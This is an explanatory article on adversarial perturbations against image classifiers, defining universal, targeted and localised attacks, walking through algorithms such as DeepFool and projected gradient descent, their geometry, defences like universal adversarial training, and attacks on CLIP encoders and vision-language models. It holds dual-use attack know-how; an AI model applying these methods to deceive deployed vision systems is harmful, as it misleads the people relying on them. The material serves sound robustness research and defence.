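# Universal, targeted and localised adversarial perturbations: what each property means and how they trade off

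## What universal, targeted and localised mean

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a trained model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. The changes are too small for a person to notice, but the classifier then gives the photograph an absurd label, often with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect in image-classifying neural networks.

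A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes a model to misclassify a large share of all images. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. A localised perturbation changes only a small part of the image, as a sticker does. Each requirement limits the attacker's options, so one would expect each to require a larger change, lower the success rate, or both. Researchers have been measuring these effects since the mid-2010s, mostly on image classifiers, where the terms are also easiest to define.

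### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each of the 50,176 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 150,528 numbers, which run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The list is usually written as x, a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions.

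A classifier turns an input x into one score per class, called logits and written f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on. The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the highest score. Softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 while keeping their order, and people read these numbers as confidences.

The gradient of a score has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient with the same procedure developers use in training, and so learn which way to change each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single step, moving each pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε according to the sign of its gradient entry. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the result back within a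 permitted limit.

That limit is the budget. Without one the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a different photograph. Carlini and Wagner set out the three usual ways of measuring the size of a change:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of ε lets every value move by up to ε.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length of the change: square the change to each value, add the squares up, take the root.
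- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, however large the difference.

No ℓp norm matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and the norms are not interchangeable. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and, separately, an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, on the 0–255 scale. These budgets allow perturbations of different sizes, even though each is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average ImageNet picture (roughly 250 and 50,000). Changing all 150,528 values in a picture by 10 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which budget the attacker had.

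### The definitions

Write δ for the perturbation. It is universal, at success rate ρ, if

P[ C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where the probability runs over images x drawn from some distribution, such as natural photographs, and δ stays within its budget. The images that count are new ones, not the ones the attacker used to compute δ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the notion in essentially this form. An image-specific perturbation, by contrast, requires a fresh computation for every picture. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, put the difference neatly: universality is just a constraint, namely that δ may not depend on the input. They also point out that no natural cutoff for ρ separates universal perturbations from the rest.

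An untargeted attack on an image x with correct label y succeeds if C(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = t, for a class t fixed in advance. With 1,000 classes, the untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes and the targeted attacker has one.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how t is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a random wrong class (the average case), the easiest wrong class (the best case) and the hardest (the worst case). They also note that an untargeted attack is equivalent to running a targeted attack towards every class and keeping the closest result. This is true for a single image but not for a universal perturbation, because an untargeted δ may send a dog to one wrong class and a lorry to another, whereas a targeted δ has to send both to t.

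Localisation needs a mask m, a list as long as the image with a 1 wherever the attacker may act and a 0 elsewhere. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was, and inside it δ takes over. The share of pixels under the mask is the area a. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used this construction with a square of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, so a was about 2%.

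This formula replaces pixels, while the earlier definitions add to them. Suppose the pixel at some position has value 200 in one photograph and 40 in another. Adding 10 gives 210 and 50, which preserves the difference between the two. Replacing both with 120 erases the original values, changing the first by −80 and the second by +80. A universal patch therefore has fixed content, but the change it makes to the image, m ⊙ (δ − x), varies from picture to picture. Patches also usually have no limit on δ except the valid range of pixel values.

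Localised noise can also be added to the image instead of replacing part of it. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) does this inside a mask, using x + (N ⊙ M). A paper's terminology may not match its formula. For example, *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) describes its patch as additive but gives the replacement formula.

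A perturbation can be sparse without being localised. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) treats attacks that may alter any 50 pixels in an image separately from attacks confined to a single 20 by 20 square. Both leave over 99% of a 224 by 224 image unchanged, but only the square is localised.

### Matters of degree

None of the properties is simply on or off. An attacker computes a universal perturbation from a base set of K images, and K can be anything from 1 upwards; Park and colleagues varied it from 1 to 256 to see what changed on the way. Another route runs through the variety of the images. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models that read microscope images of tissue, separates perturbations made for one image, for one diagnostic class and for everything. (The authors call the first kind "patch-specific", where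 a patch is a tile of tissue and not a sticker.)

Targeting is naturally measured by how many outputs the attacker would accept. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) lists four goals, which range from lowering the model's confidence, through causing any misclassification, to forcing a chosen class, and then to forcing a chosen class on a specific input. Real attackers' goals often fall between the extremes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that in malware detection, the important error is classifying a malicious program as harmless, and attackers may have no interest in causing the reverse.

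The range from untargeted to targeted success is much wider for models that write text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines targeted success as an exact match with a preset sentence and untargeted success as any different text, even if only one word has been replaced by a synonym. However, the paper's algorithm uses text similarity to decide when to stop. A targeted attack ends once the output is close enough to the preset sentence, which is easier than matching it exactly. An untargeted attack ends once the output is far enough from the original text, which is harder than merely differing from it.

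The perturbed area can range from one pixel to the entire image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes an attack by Su and colleagues that changed the label of about 71% of the tested images by altering a single pixel in each. The replacement formula isn't useful for whole-image attacks, because a patch with a = 100% replaces the original with another picture. These attacks instead add a perturbation to the image, with a tight limit on the change to each value or on the perturbation's total length.

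### One objective for every case

A single optimisation problem covers all of this. The attacker looks for the δ, within an allowed set Δ, that minimises

E[ L( f(A(x, δ, m(p))), t ) ].

Here A is the operation that puts δ on the image, by adding or by replacing, and m(p) is the mask moved to position p. The loss L is small when the scores favour class t. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in t. E is the average over images x and positions p. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) maximised the equivalent average of log-confidence over images, locations and transformations such as rotation. Park and colleagues minimised the average loss without a mask.

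Universality changes only the average. The solution is image-specific if the average covers one image, while averaging over K images produces a candidate universal perturbation that the attacker must then test on other images. Localisation changes A, the mask and Δ. Targeting changes the loss L, which an untargeted attacker replaces with one that pushes the classifier away from the correct class y. Croce and colleagues use the score of y minus the highest other score, which falls below zero exactly when the classifier errs. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of loss, as Karmon and colleagues do by raising the target's score and lowering that of the currently predicted class in the same step.

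The formula should average over the patch position p if the attacker cannot control where the patch lands. If the attacker can choose the position, a search for the best p should replace the average, as Croce and colleagues do for each image. Choosing the position makes the attack easier, so a comparison of patch sizes that ignores this difference will be misleading.

The objective is also a proxy for the success rate, which is what attackers care about. They can't optimise the success rate directly with gradients because it is constant almost everywhere. The average loss can be low when a perturbation succeeds by a wide margin on some images and narrowly fails on the rest.

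Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, sorted attacks into four types by whether they are universal or image-dependent and whether they are targeted or untargeted. Also separating localised attacks from the rest gives eight types. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the geometry described below to find very small untargeted changes.

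| Works on | Goal | Region | A known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Any wrong class | Whole image | DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| One image | Chosen class | Whole image | The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks of Carlini and Wagner |
| One image | Any wrong class | Localised | 20 × 20 patches, by Croce and colleagues |
| One image | Chosen class | Localised | Single-image noise squares, by Karmon and colleagues |
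| Most images | Any wrong class | Whole image | The first universal perturbations, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| Most images | Chosen class | Whole image | Generated perturbations, by Poursaeed and colleagues |
| Most images | Any wrong class | Localised | The check-out patch of *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* |
| Most images | Chosen class | Localised | The printable patch of Brown and colleagues |

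Comparing the success rates from the eight publications in this table does not show how much harder each property makes an attack, because their networks, perturbation budgets, image sizes and definitions of success differ.

### What counts as a success

Suppose an attacker has a universal perturbation meant to make a classifier label any image "toaster", and tries it on ten photographs, none of which shows a toaster. Before the attack, the classifier labels nine of them correctly. Afterwards, it labels six as "toaster", three of them with at least 90% confidence. Two more change to some other wrong label. The last two keep their original labels, one of which was already wrong.

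The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, is 80%. The error rate is 90% because it also counts an image the model had already misclassified. The target success rate is 60%, or 30% if success requires 90% confidence. All four figures describe the same perturbation on the same ten images. A rival perturbation with a reported success rate of 70% could be better or worse, depending on which of these rates was reported.

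Gaps this large occur in practice. When Karmon and colleagues placed universal noise squares with valid pixel values on 100 new images, the model predicted the target class in 74.1% of attempts, but with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%. It no longer predicted the original class in 78.9%.

Success rates are also hard to compare because they are calculated over different sets of images. Croce and colleagues compute some success rates only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and elsewhere report the error over all images. Park and colleagues define target success over the whole distribution, which includes images that already belong to the target class t. In their main dataset, which has ten classes, a perturbation that does nothing would therefore score about 10%. With a thousand equally common classes, it would score about 0.1%.

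### Transfer, physical robustness and visibility

Other properties often accompany these three, and the literature does not always distinguish them. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not made for. Akhtar and Mian use "universal" only for perturbations that do not depend on the image, and contrast this with transferability. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the distinction slightly less clear by calling their perturbations "doubly universal", meaning universal across both images and networks. More recent work names the properties separately. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) presents a method meant to produce one perturbation that is universal, targeted and transferable, for use against commercial models that handle both text and images.

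Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot see inside the model. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Researchers commonly use "white-box" more loosely, for access to parameters and gradients. NIST also uses "targeted poisoning" for corrupting training data so that the model fails on particular inputs. "Targeted" there refers to the inputs the attacker chose, whereas a targeted perturbation aims for an output the attacker chose.

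A perturbation is physically robust if it still works after being printed and when the camera angle, lighting or position changes. Brown and colleagues list this as a separate property from universal and targeted, and partly achieve it by averaging over rotations, scales and positions. A localised perturbation is not necessarily physically robust. Karmon and colleagues made squares that each worked on a single image, but these failed when shifted by one pixel, and the network returned to the original class with high confidence.

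People most easily confuse locality with visibility. Many patches are garish because nothing limits their colours, but Brown and colleagues disguised theirs as a tie-dye pattern and kept much of its effect. *IAP* (2025) optimises patches so that people should not notice them, but acknowledges that most such work has been untargeted because it is difficult to combine stealth with success. Ai and colleagues argue that altering a few tiles disturbs a picture less than spreading noise across all of it, at least when the attacker can see only the model's final text. Their comparison concerns how much noise each method needs in that setting, and would not carry over to a white-box attacker, who needs very little noise.

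### The distance to another class

Much of the reasoning about costs rests on a simple approximation. Near a given image, treat every score as a straight-line function of the pixels. Let c be the current class. The margin of class t is m_t = f_c(x) − f_t(x), the lead that t has to make up (the subscript distinguishes it from the mask m). Let w_t be the gradient of f_t minus the gradient of f_c, which is the direction in which t gains on c fastest. A small change δ closes the gap by w_t · δ, the sum of the products of their entries, so t draws level when

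w_t · δ = m_t.

For a δ of given length, the left side is largest when δ points along w_t, and it then equals ‖w_t‖ times the length of δ. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches t is therefore

m_t / ‖w_t‖.

Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the score for "dog" is 2 points behind the score for "cat", with ‖w‖ = 0.5, and the score for "toaster" is 6 points behind, with ‖w‖ = 3. Dividing each gap by ‖w‖ gives a distance of 4 for "dog" and 2 for "toaster". "Toaster" is nearer even though it is the less likely label, because its score responds more strongly to changes in the pixels.

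An untargeted attacker can use the smallest of these distances over all classes, but a targeted attacker must use the distance for t. The formula gives the distance to the point where t's score equals the current class's score. If a third class scores higher than both at that point, a larger change is needed to make t the predicted class. This can't happen with the nearest class, because no other boundary is closer.

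For an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding distance is m_t divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_t. If those entries are all of similar size, that sum is about √d times ‖w_t‖, or 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. Changes too faint to see can alter the label because there are 150,528 of them and their effects add up in the same direction.

Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool applies the formula, moves the image, computes new gradients and repeats until the label changes. On the GoogLeNet network, the perturbations it found had an average length of 0.19% of the image's own. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to change the label on 90% of the images, and only the attack differed, not the network. Any experimental figure for how much extra perturbation a property requires likewise depends on the best attack tried so far, and a better attack may lower it.

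A universal perturbation δ must satisfy many inequalities instead of the single equation. Each image x has its own margin m_t(x) and its own vector w_t(x), and the same δ must satisfy w_t(x) · δ ≥ m_t(x) for most images. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this as laying all the images on top of one another and looking for one vector that moves each of them across a boundary. If the vectors w_t(x) pointed in unrelated directions, no short δ could do that.

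## How one perturbation can work on many images

The vectors for different images are related closely enough that one faint pattern can change the labels a classifier assigns to most photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this with an algorithm that builds the pattern one image at a time.

### The original algorithm

The attacker picks a base set of images, a budget and a fooling rate to aim for, and starts from δ = 0. The algorithm then goes through the base set. For each image x:

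1. It adds the current δ to x. If the label has already changed, it moves on to the next image.
2. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from x + δ to find the smallest extra change r that alters the label.
3. It replaces δ with δ + r.
4. If the new δ exceeds the budget, it substitutes the nearest permitted perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, this means cutting every entry back to the range from −10 to 10. Under an ℓ2 budget, it means shrinking the whole vector.

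After each pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on the base set and starts another pass if the rate is below the target. The rate is not guaranteed to reach the target, because both the correction for one image and the cut in step 4 can undo the effect on other images. The algorithm stops at the first universal perturbation that reaches the target, which may not be the smallest one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 other images. The networks were the leading image classifiers of 2012 to 2015.

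| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget of 2,000 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the base set were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from a base set of only 500 images, too few to include one from each class, still fooled the network on more than 30% of new images.

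A network can have more than one universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the base set, the algorithm produced a different pattern each time, and any two of the five they compared were nearly perpendicular. The patterns also fooled other networks, to varying degrees. The one made for VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 54% to 74% on the other five networks, while the one made for GoogLeNet had a rate of 39% to 46%.

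### Gradient steps on small batches

DeepFool is iterative, so running it separately for thousands of images is slow. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) replaced it with projected gradient descent on small batches of images. Each step changes the shared δ to raise the average loss on a new batch.

Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. If confidence in the correct class drops to one in a billion on one image, that image adds 20.7 to the total, about as much as thirty images on which confidence drops to one half. Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss for each image to prevent this. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, independently did the same, and set the cap so that lowering confidence in the correct class below 20% does not increase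 the loss further.

Shafahi and colleagues gave both methods the same 5,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and ten passes over the data. The older algorithm cut the accuracy of Inception-V1 on new images from 69.7% to 40.7%, and the gradient method cut it to 19.8%. On VGG-16, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% with the older algorithm and to 22.5% with the gradient method. The gradient method was also about 20 times faster on Inception-V1 and 6 times faster on VGG-16. With more passes, the two methods might have come closer in accuracy, but the difference in running time would have grown.

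The choice of optimiser also affects how well a universal attack works. Against a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, plain gradient steps left accuracy at 42.6%, while three other standard update rules reduced it to between 13% and 14%. A universal attack may therefore give weak results because its optimiser is poor.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes the same move from DeepFool to projected gradient descent and lists methods that need no labels or no images. Akhtar and Mian describe a method that needs only a few images because it computes the input directions to which a network's internal layers respond most strongly.

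### What a shared direction costs

Write r for the smallest change that alters the label of a given image x. It runs from x to the nearest boundary and meets that boundary at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, another perturbation δ crosses it when

r · δ ≥ ‖r‖².

The left side equals ‖r‖ times ‖δ‖ times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Dividing by ‖r‖ cos θ gives

‖δ‖ ≥ ‖r‖ / cos θ.

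A perturbation at an angle θ to the image's own best direction has to be 1/cos θ times as long as one along that direction to reach the same boundary. At 60° it has to be twice as long, and at 80° nearly six times. At 90° or more it can't reach the boundary at any length.

Suppose two images each lie at distance 1 from a boundary and their best directions are perpendicular. The shortest perturbation that works on both is the sum of their individual shortest perturbations, which has length √2 and makes a 45° angle with each. For K such images with mutually perpendicular directions, the shortest has length √K. If two images have exactly opposite directions, no single perturbation takes both across their boundaries.

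For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image, and that this is roughly √d times ‖r‖. Since d is 150,528, √d is about 388 and ‖r‖ is about 52. Their universal perturbation had length 2,000, about 39 times ‖r‖. In the flat approximation, a perturbation of this length crosses the boundary if cos θ is at least 1/39, which means θ is at most about 88.5°. This is a strong alignment in so many dimensions, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 and so needs ten times the length.

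The factor of 39 is only a rough guide, because it compares typical lengths, the chosen budget of 2,000 is not the smallest that works, and real boundaries curve. The ratio is also smaller under an ℓ∞ budget. Shafahi and colleagues note that image-specific attacks on ImageNet classifiers often do considerable damage with a change of 2 per value, while universal attacks of the time used 10.

Mummadi and colleagues prove that, under the same budget, the best image-specific attack does at least as much damage as the best universal one, because an attacker who may choose a new perturbation for every image may also choose the same one every time. Their pictures suggest a reason why the image-specific attack usually does more. It can weaken what is already in the photograph, such as the edge of a windowsill, as well as add traces of something else. A universal perturbation can only add, because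 the attacker does not know where the edges will be, so it has to add more strongly.

### Why the boundaries line up

To find out how far the best directions agree, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r for many images on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how the columns spread over a set of perpendicular directions. These values fell quickly, whereas they would fall slowly if the columns were unrelated, since no direction would account for much more than any other. Most of the vectors therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

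The team then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions. It had a fooling rate of 38% on new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's own perturbation. Shared boundary directions therefore account for a good part of the effect, but a random vector from the subspace is much less effective than the optimised perturbation.

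Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) formalised this picture in two theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. In both, they measure length in units of the distance from an image to its nearest boundary, and they assume this distance is the same for all images.

The first theorem assumes that the boundaries near the images are roughly flat and that almost all the vectors r lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then, for any small failure rate η, there is a vector v of length at most √(e·m)/η, where e ≈ 2.718, such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − η of the images. This bound grows with √m, whereas the length of random noise grows with √d.

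The "or" weakens the result considerably. In a linear classifier with two classes, any v that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other away from it, so a single fixed perturbation works on only about half the images if the classes are equally common. The bound is also loose. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999, and a failure rate of 20% gives a perturbation about 260 times as long as the image-specific one, not far below the factor of 388 for random noise. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model cannot fully explain how vulnerable these networks are.

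The second theorem takes curvature into account. Suppose an image lies inside a disc of radius 50, at distance 1 from the edge. A perturbation pointing straight out reaches the edge after 1 unit, and one at right angles to that reaches it after √99, or about 10 units. If the edge were straight, the second perturbation would never reach it. Curvature is called positive when the boundary bends around the image like this, and it shortens the perturbation needed in a poorly aligned direction. For a direction with cos θ = 0.1, the flat formula gives a length of 10, but a length of 6.2 is enough in the disc.

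Suppose that, for almost all images, the boundary has positive curvature of at least κ along most directions in some shared subspace of m dimensions, and that this holds out to a sufficient distance from the image. Then there is a universal perturbation with a length of about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, up to a factor that depends on the failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about the vectors r, and it applies to a single perturbation whose sign is fixed across images. The proof draws random vectors from the subspace, which also provides a method for finding such a perturbation.

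The theorem does not prove that trained networks satisfy its assumptions, so the team tested this by experiment. They used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundaries of LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, curved most on average. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. This roughly matched the original algorithm, which required at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of the r's did clearly worse. On both LeNet and CaffeNet, the original algorithm's perturbations also pointed in strongly curved directions, although the algorithm does not explicitly use curvature. The boundaries were almost flat in most other directions.

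The evidence for curvature is good, though the 85% rate comes from one small network. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of this research, cautions that curved boundaries are not in general easier to cross than flat ones, because that depends on the distance to the boundary. In trained neural networks, however, the curved directions coincide with the vulnerable ones.

According to *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), a universal perturbation contains features that the network recognises even without an image, and these are so strong that the image it is added to acts like noise. Image-specific perturbations looked like noise when fed to the network alone, and produced adversarial features only when combined with their image. This account is compatible with the one based on the shape of the decision boundaries,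 since it describes what the network computes when the attack succeeds. It also suggests that the network will assign the same label to every image.

### Dominant labels

An untargeted universal perturbation often pushes many images toward the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of what their perturbation did to GoogLeNet, with an arrow from class i to class j if most images of class i received label j. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to a single label. The researchers had not chosen these dominant labels, and guessed that they occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from anywhere. Mummadi and colleagues saw a more extreme case, in which a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label.

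Something like this has to happen in a linear classifier, whose score for class i is the dot product of a fixed vector w_i and the image. Adding δ raises that score by w_i · δ, the same amount for every image. An image can therefore move only to a class whose score rises by more than that of its present class. No perturbation can send dogs to cats, cats to lorries and lorries back to dogs, because each step needs a larger rise than the last. Every chain of moves must therefore end, and no image leaves the class whose score rises most.

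A small perturbation can also send all images to one class. Suppose the vectors w_i all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. The most efficient direction from class i to class c is w_c − w_i. A perturbation along w_c is at 45° to that direction for every i, so for each image it needs to be only 41% longer than the shortest perturbation that moves that image to c. Deep networks are not linear, but the same reasoning applies to the extent that a perturbation changes each score by a similar amount on all images.

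In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that moving along certain directions changes a deep network's classification in roughly the same way for many images. They chose a class and computed the directions in which the boundary between it and all the others curves most. Moving along a positively curved direction pushed images into the chosen class almost regardless of what they showed. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a mild diamond-stripe pattern made the network classify a deer as a frog, and subtracting the pattern had the same effect. Moving along negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class.

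The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks is thus much less sharp for universal perturbations than for image-specific ones. Suppose an untargeted perturbation has a fooling rate of 80% and nearly all the images whose labels change are classified as "joystick". Its target success rate for "joystick" is then close to 80% too. It counts as untargeted only because the attacker did not name the class beforehand. An attacker who runs the optimisation once and notes the dominant label can then use the same perturbation as a targeted attack for that class. Only choosing a different class requires further optimisation. This reasoning is weaker where there are several dominant labels, as in GoogLeNet, and weaker still for networks trained to resist universal perturbations, whose errors are spread over many more classes, as Mummadi and colleagues found.

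### Training against a fixed pattern

Universality also helps the defender, because a network can learn to ignore a pattern that is the same for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were the first to try this. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, continued training the network on images that contained them, and then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. It was 80.0% after a second round, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. Based on their geometric analysis, this may be because the subspace of curved directions contains many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, so a network that has learned to resist ten of them is still vulnerable to others.

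Later defences update the perturbation while the network trains. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single δ and alternate between training the network to resist the current δ and updating δ to fool the updated network. This universal adversarial training takes about twice as long as normal training. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, it raised accuracy under universal attack from 9.2% to 91.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 93.5%. Standard adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation for each image, reached 86.1% under universal attack and 87.3% on clean images, and took about four times as much computation as the universal version.

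The defence reduced accuracy on clean images more on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The protection does not extend to perturbations tailored to individual images. The CIFAR-10 network that withstood universal attacks well classified only 17.2% of images correctly under an image-specific attack.

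Mummadi and colleagues took a middle course called shared adversarial training. They divided each training batch into small groups and computed one perturbation per group. The larger the group, the closer its perturbation is to a universal one. They measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ size at which a universal perturbation made the network misclassify 75% of images. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, this size rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy on clean images fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. For a CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 14.9 to 44.1, while clean accuracy fell by a little over three percentage points. Perturbations this large are plainly visible. The team measured these sizes with the strongest attack they could run, so a better attack could lower them.

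In an experiment on street scenes, Mummadi and colleagues found that shared adversarial training protected a network better than standard adversarial training against universal perturbations, but worse against image-specific ones. The network labelled every pixel, and the attacker tried to make it report one particular scene whatever the camera saw. Standard training raised the size of the universal perturbation the attacker needed from about 20 to 62.5, and shared training raised it to 111.7. For image-specific perturbations, the necessary size was 11 after standard training and 5.9 after shared training. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that shared training mostly teaches a network to disregard added structure, which does little against perturbations that erase existing structure. Jetley and colleagues give a reason to expect some loss of accuracy from any such defence, since the directions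 in which networks are most vulnerable are also the ones they use to classify clean images.

A more recent defence keeps this loss small. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that a universal perturbation concentrates activity in the deeper layers on a few features. They briefly retrained networks on images altered to produce the same concentration, using at most 5% of the original training data. Across seven convolutional networks, the average target success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two points. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, brought the success rate down to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Sun and colleagues tested the repaired networks with perturbations trained on the original ones. Computing new perturbations against the repaired network,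 as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with VGG-F, is a harder test.

### Vision transformers and CLIP encoders

Nearly all the networks discussed so far are convolutional: they slide small filters across the image. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compute how the tiles relate to one another. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that recent work has found limits to how well universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks work on transformers. Transformers are still vulnerable to perturbations designed for them.

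The broadest evidence concerns CLIP, a family of models that convert images and captions into vectors and learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. A CLIP model can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of the class names, and many chatbots that accept images use a CLIP encoder to process them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single perturbation that changes an image's vector as much as possible. They optimised it against a pool of up to 64 publicly available encoders, concentrating at each step on those it had so far affected least. The ℓ∞ budget was 12 on the 0–255 scale, slightly more than the 10 used in the early experiments.

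They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool. They measured success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroyed, so a fall from 70% to 25.6% counts as 63.4%. The perturbation scored 63.4% on ImageNet and averaged 75.6% over eight image collections. The best earlier universal method averaged 51.6%, and the same attack optimised against a single encoder averaged 48.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the number and variety of encoders in the pool. Perturbations made on convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers, while those made on transformers also worked against convolutional encoders.

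The same perturbation also damaged larger models that describe images in words, though much less evenly. On one standard set of photographs, it cut BLIP2's caption score by 64% but LLaVA's by only 30%. On one set of questions about images, MiniGPT-4's score fell by just 4%. These models contain other image encoders and additional trained components, and the attack did not account for either.

*LAMP* (2026) extends universal attacks to models that take several images at once. It also uses a budget of 12 and reports that larger budgets make the perturbation more visible without raising the success rate much. Two earlier universal methods succeeded 36% to 50% of the time on Mantis-CLIP, one such model. Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training fails to protect CLIP encoders when the attacker switches to another kind of universal perturbation, such as one with an ℓ2 budget or a patch.

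## What it costs to force a chosen class

A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier has to force one chosen class, while an untargeted attack can succeed with any of the 999 wrong classes. For a single image, forcing the chosen class usually takes a larger perturbation. A universal perturbation normally has a fixed size limit, so targeting a class lowers its success rate instead.

### The nearest boundary and the chosen one

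In the straight-line approximation, the untargeted attacker has to cover only the distance to the nearest boundary of the current class c,

min over t ≠ c of m_t / ‖w_t‖,

which is how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues choose each step in DeepFool. In their picture, the images that a linear classifier assigns to c fill a region with flat faces, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. The targeted attacker has to end up inside the region of class t, which may lie behind a distant face or not touch the region of c at all.

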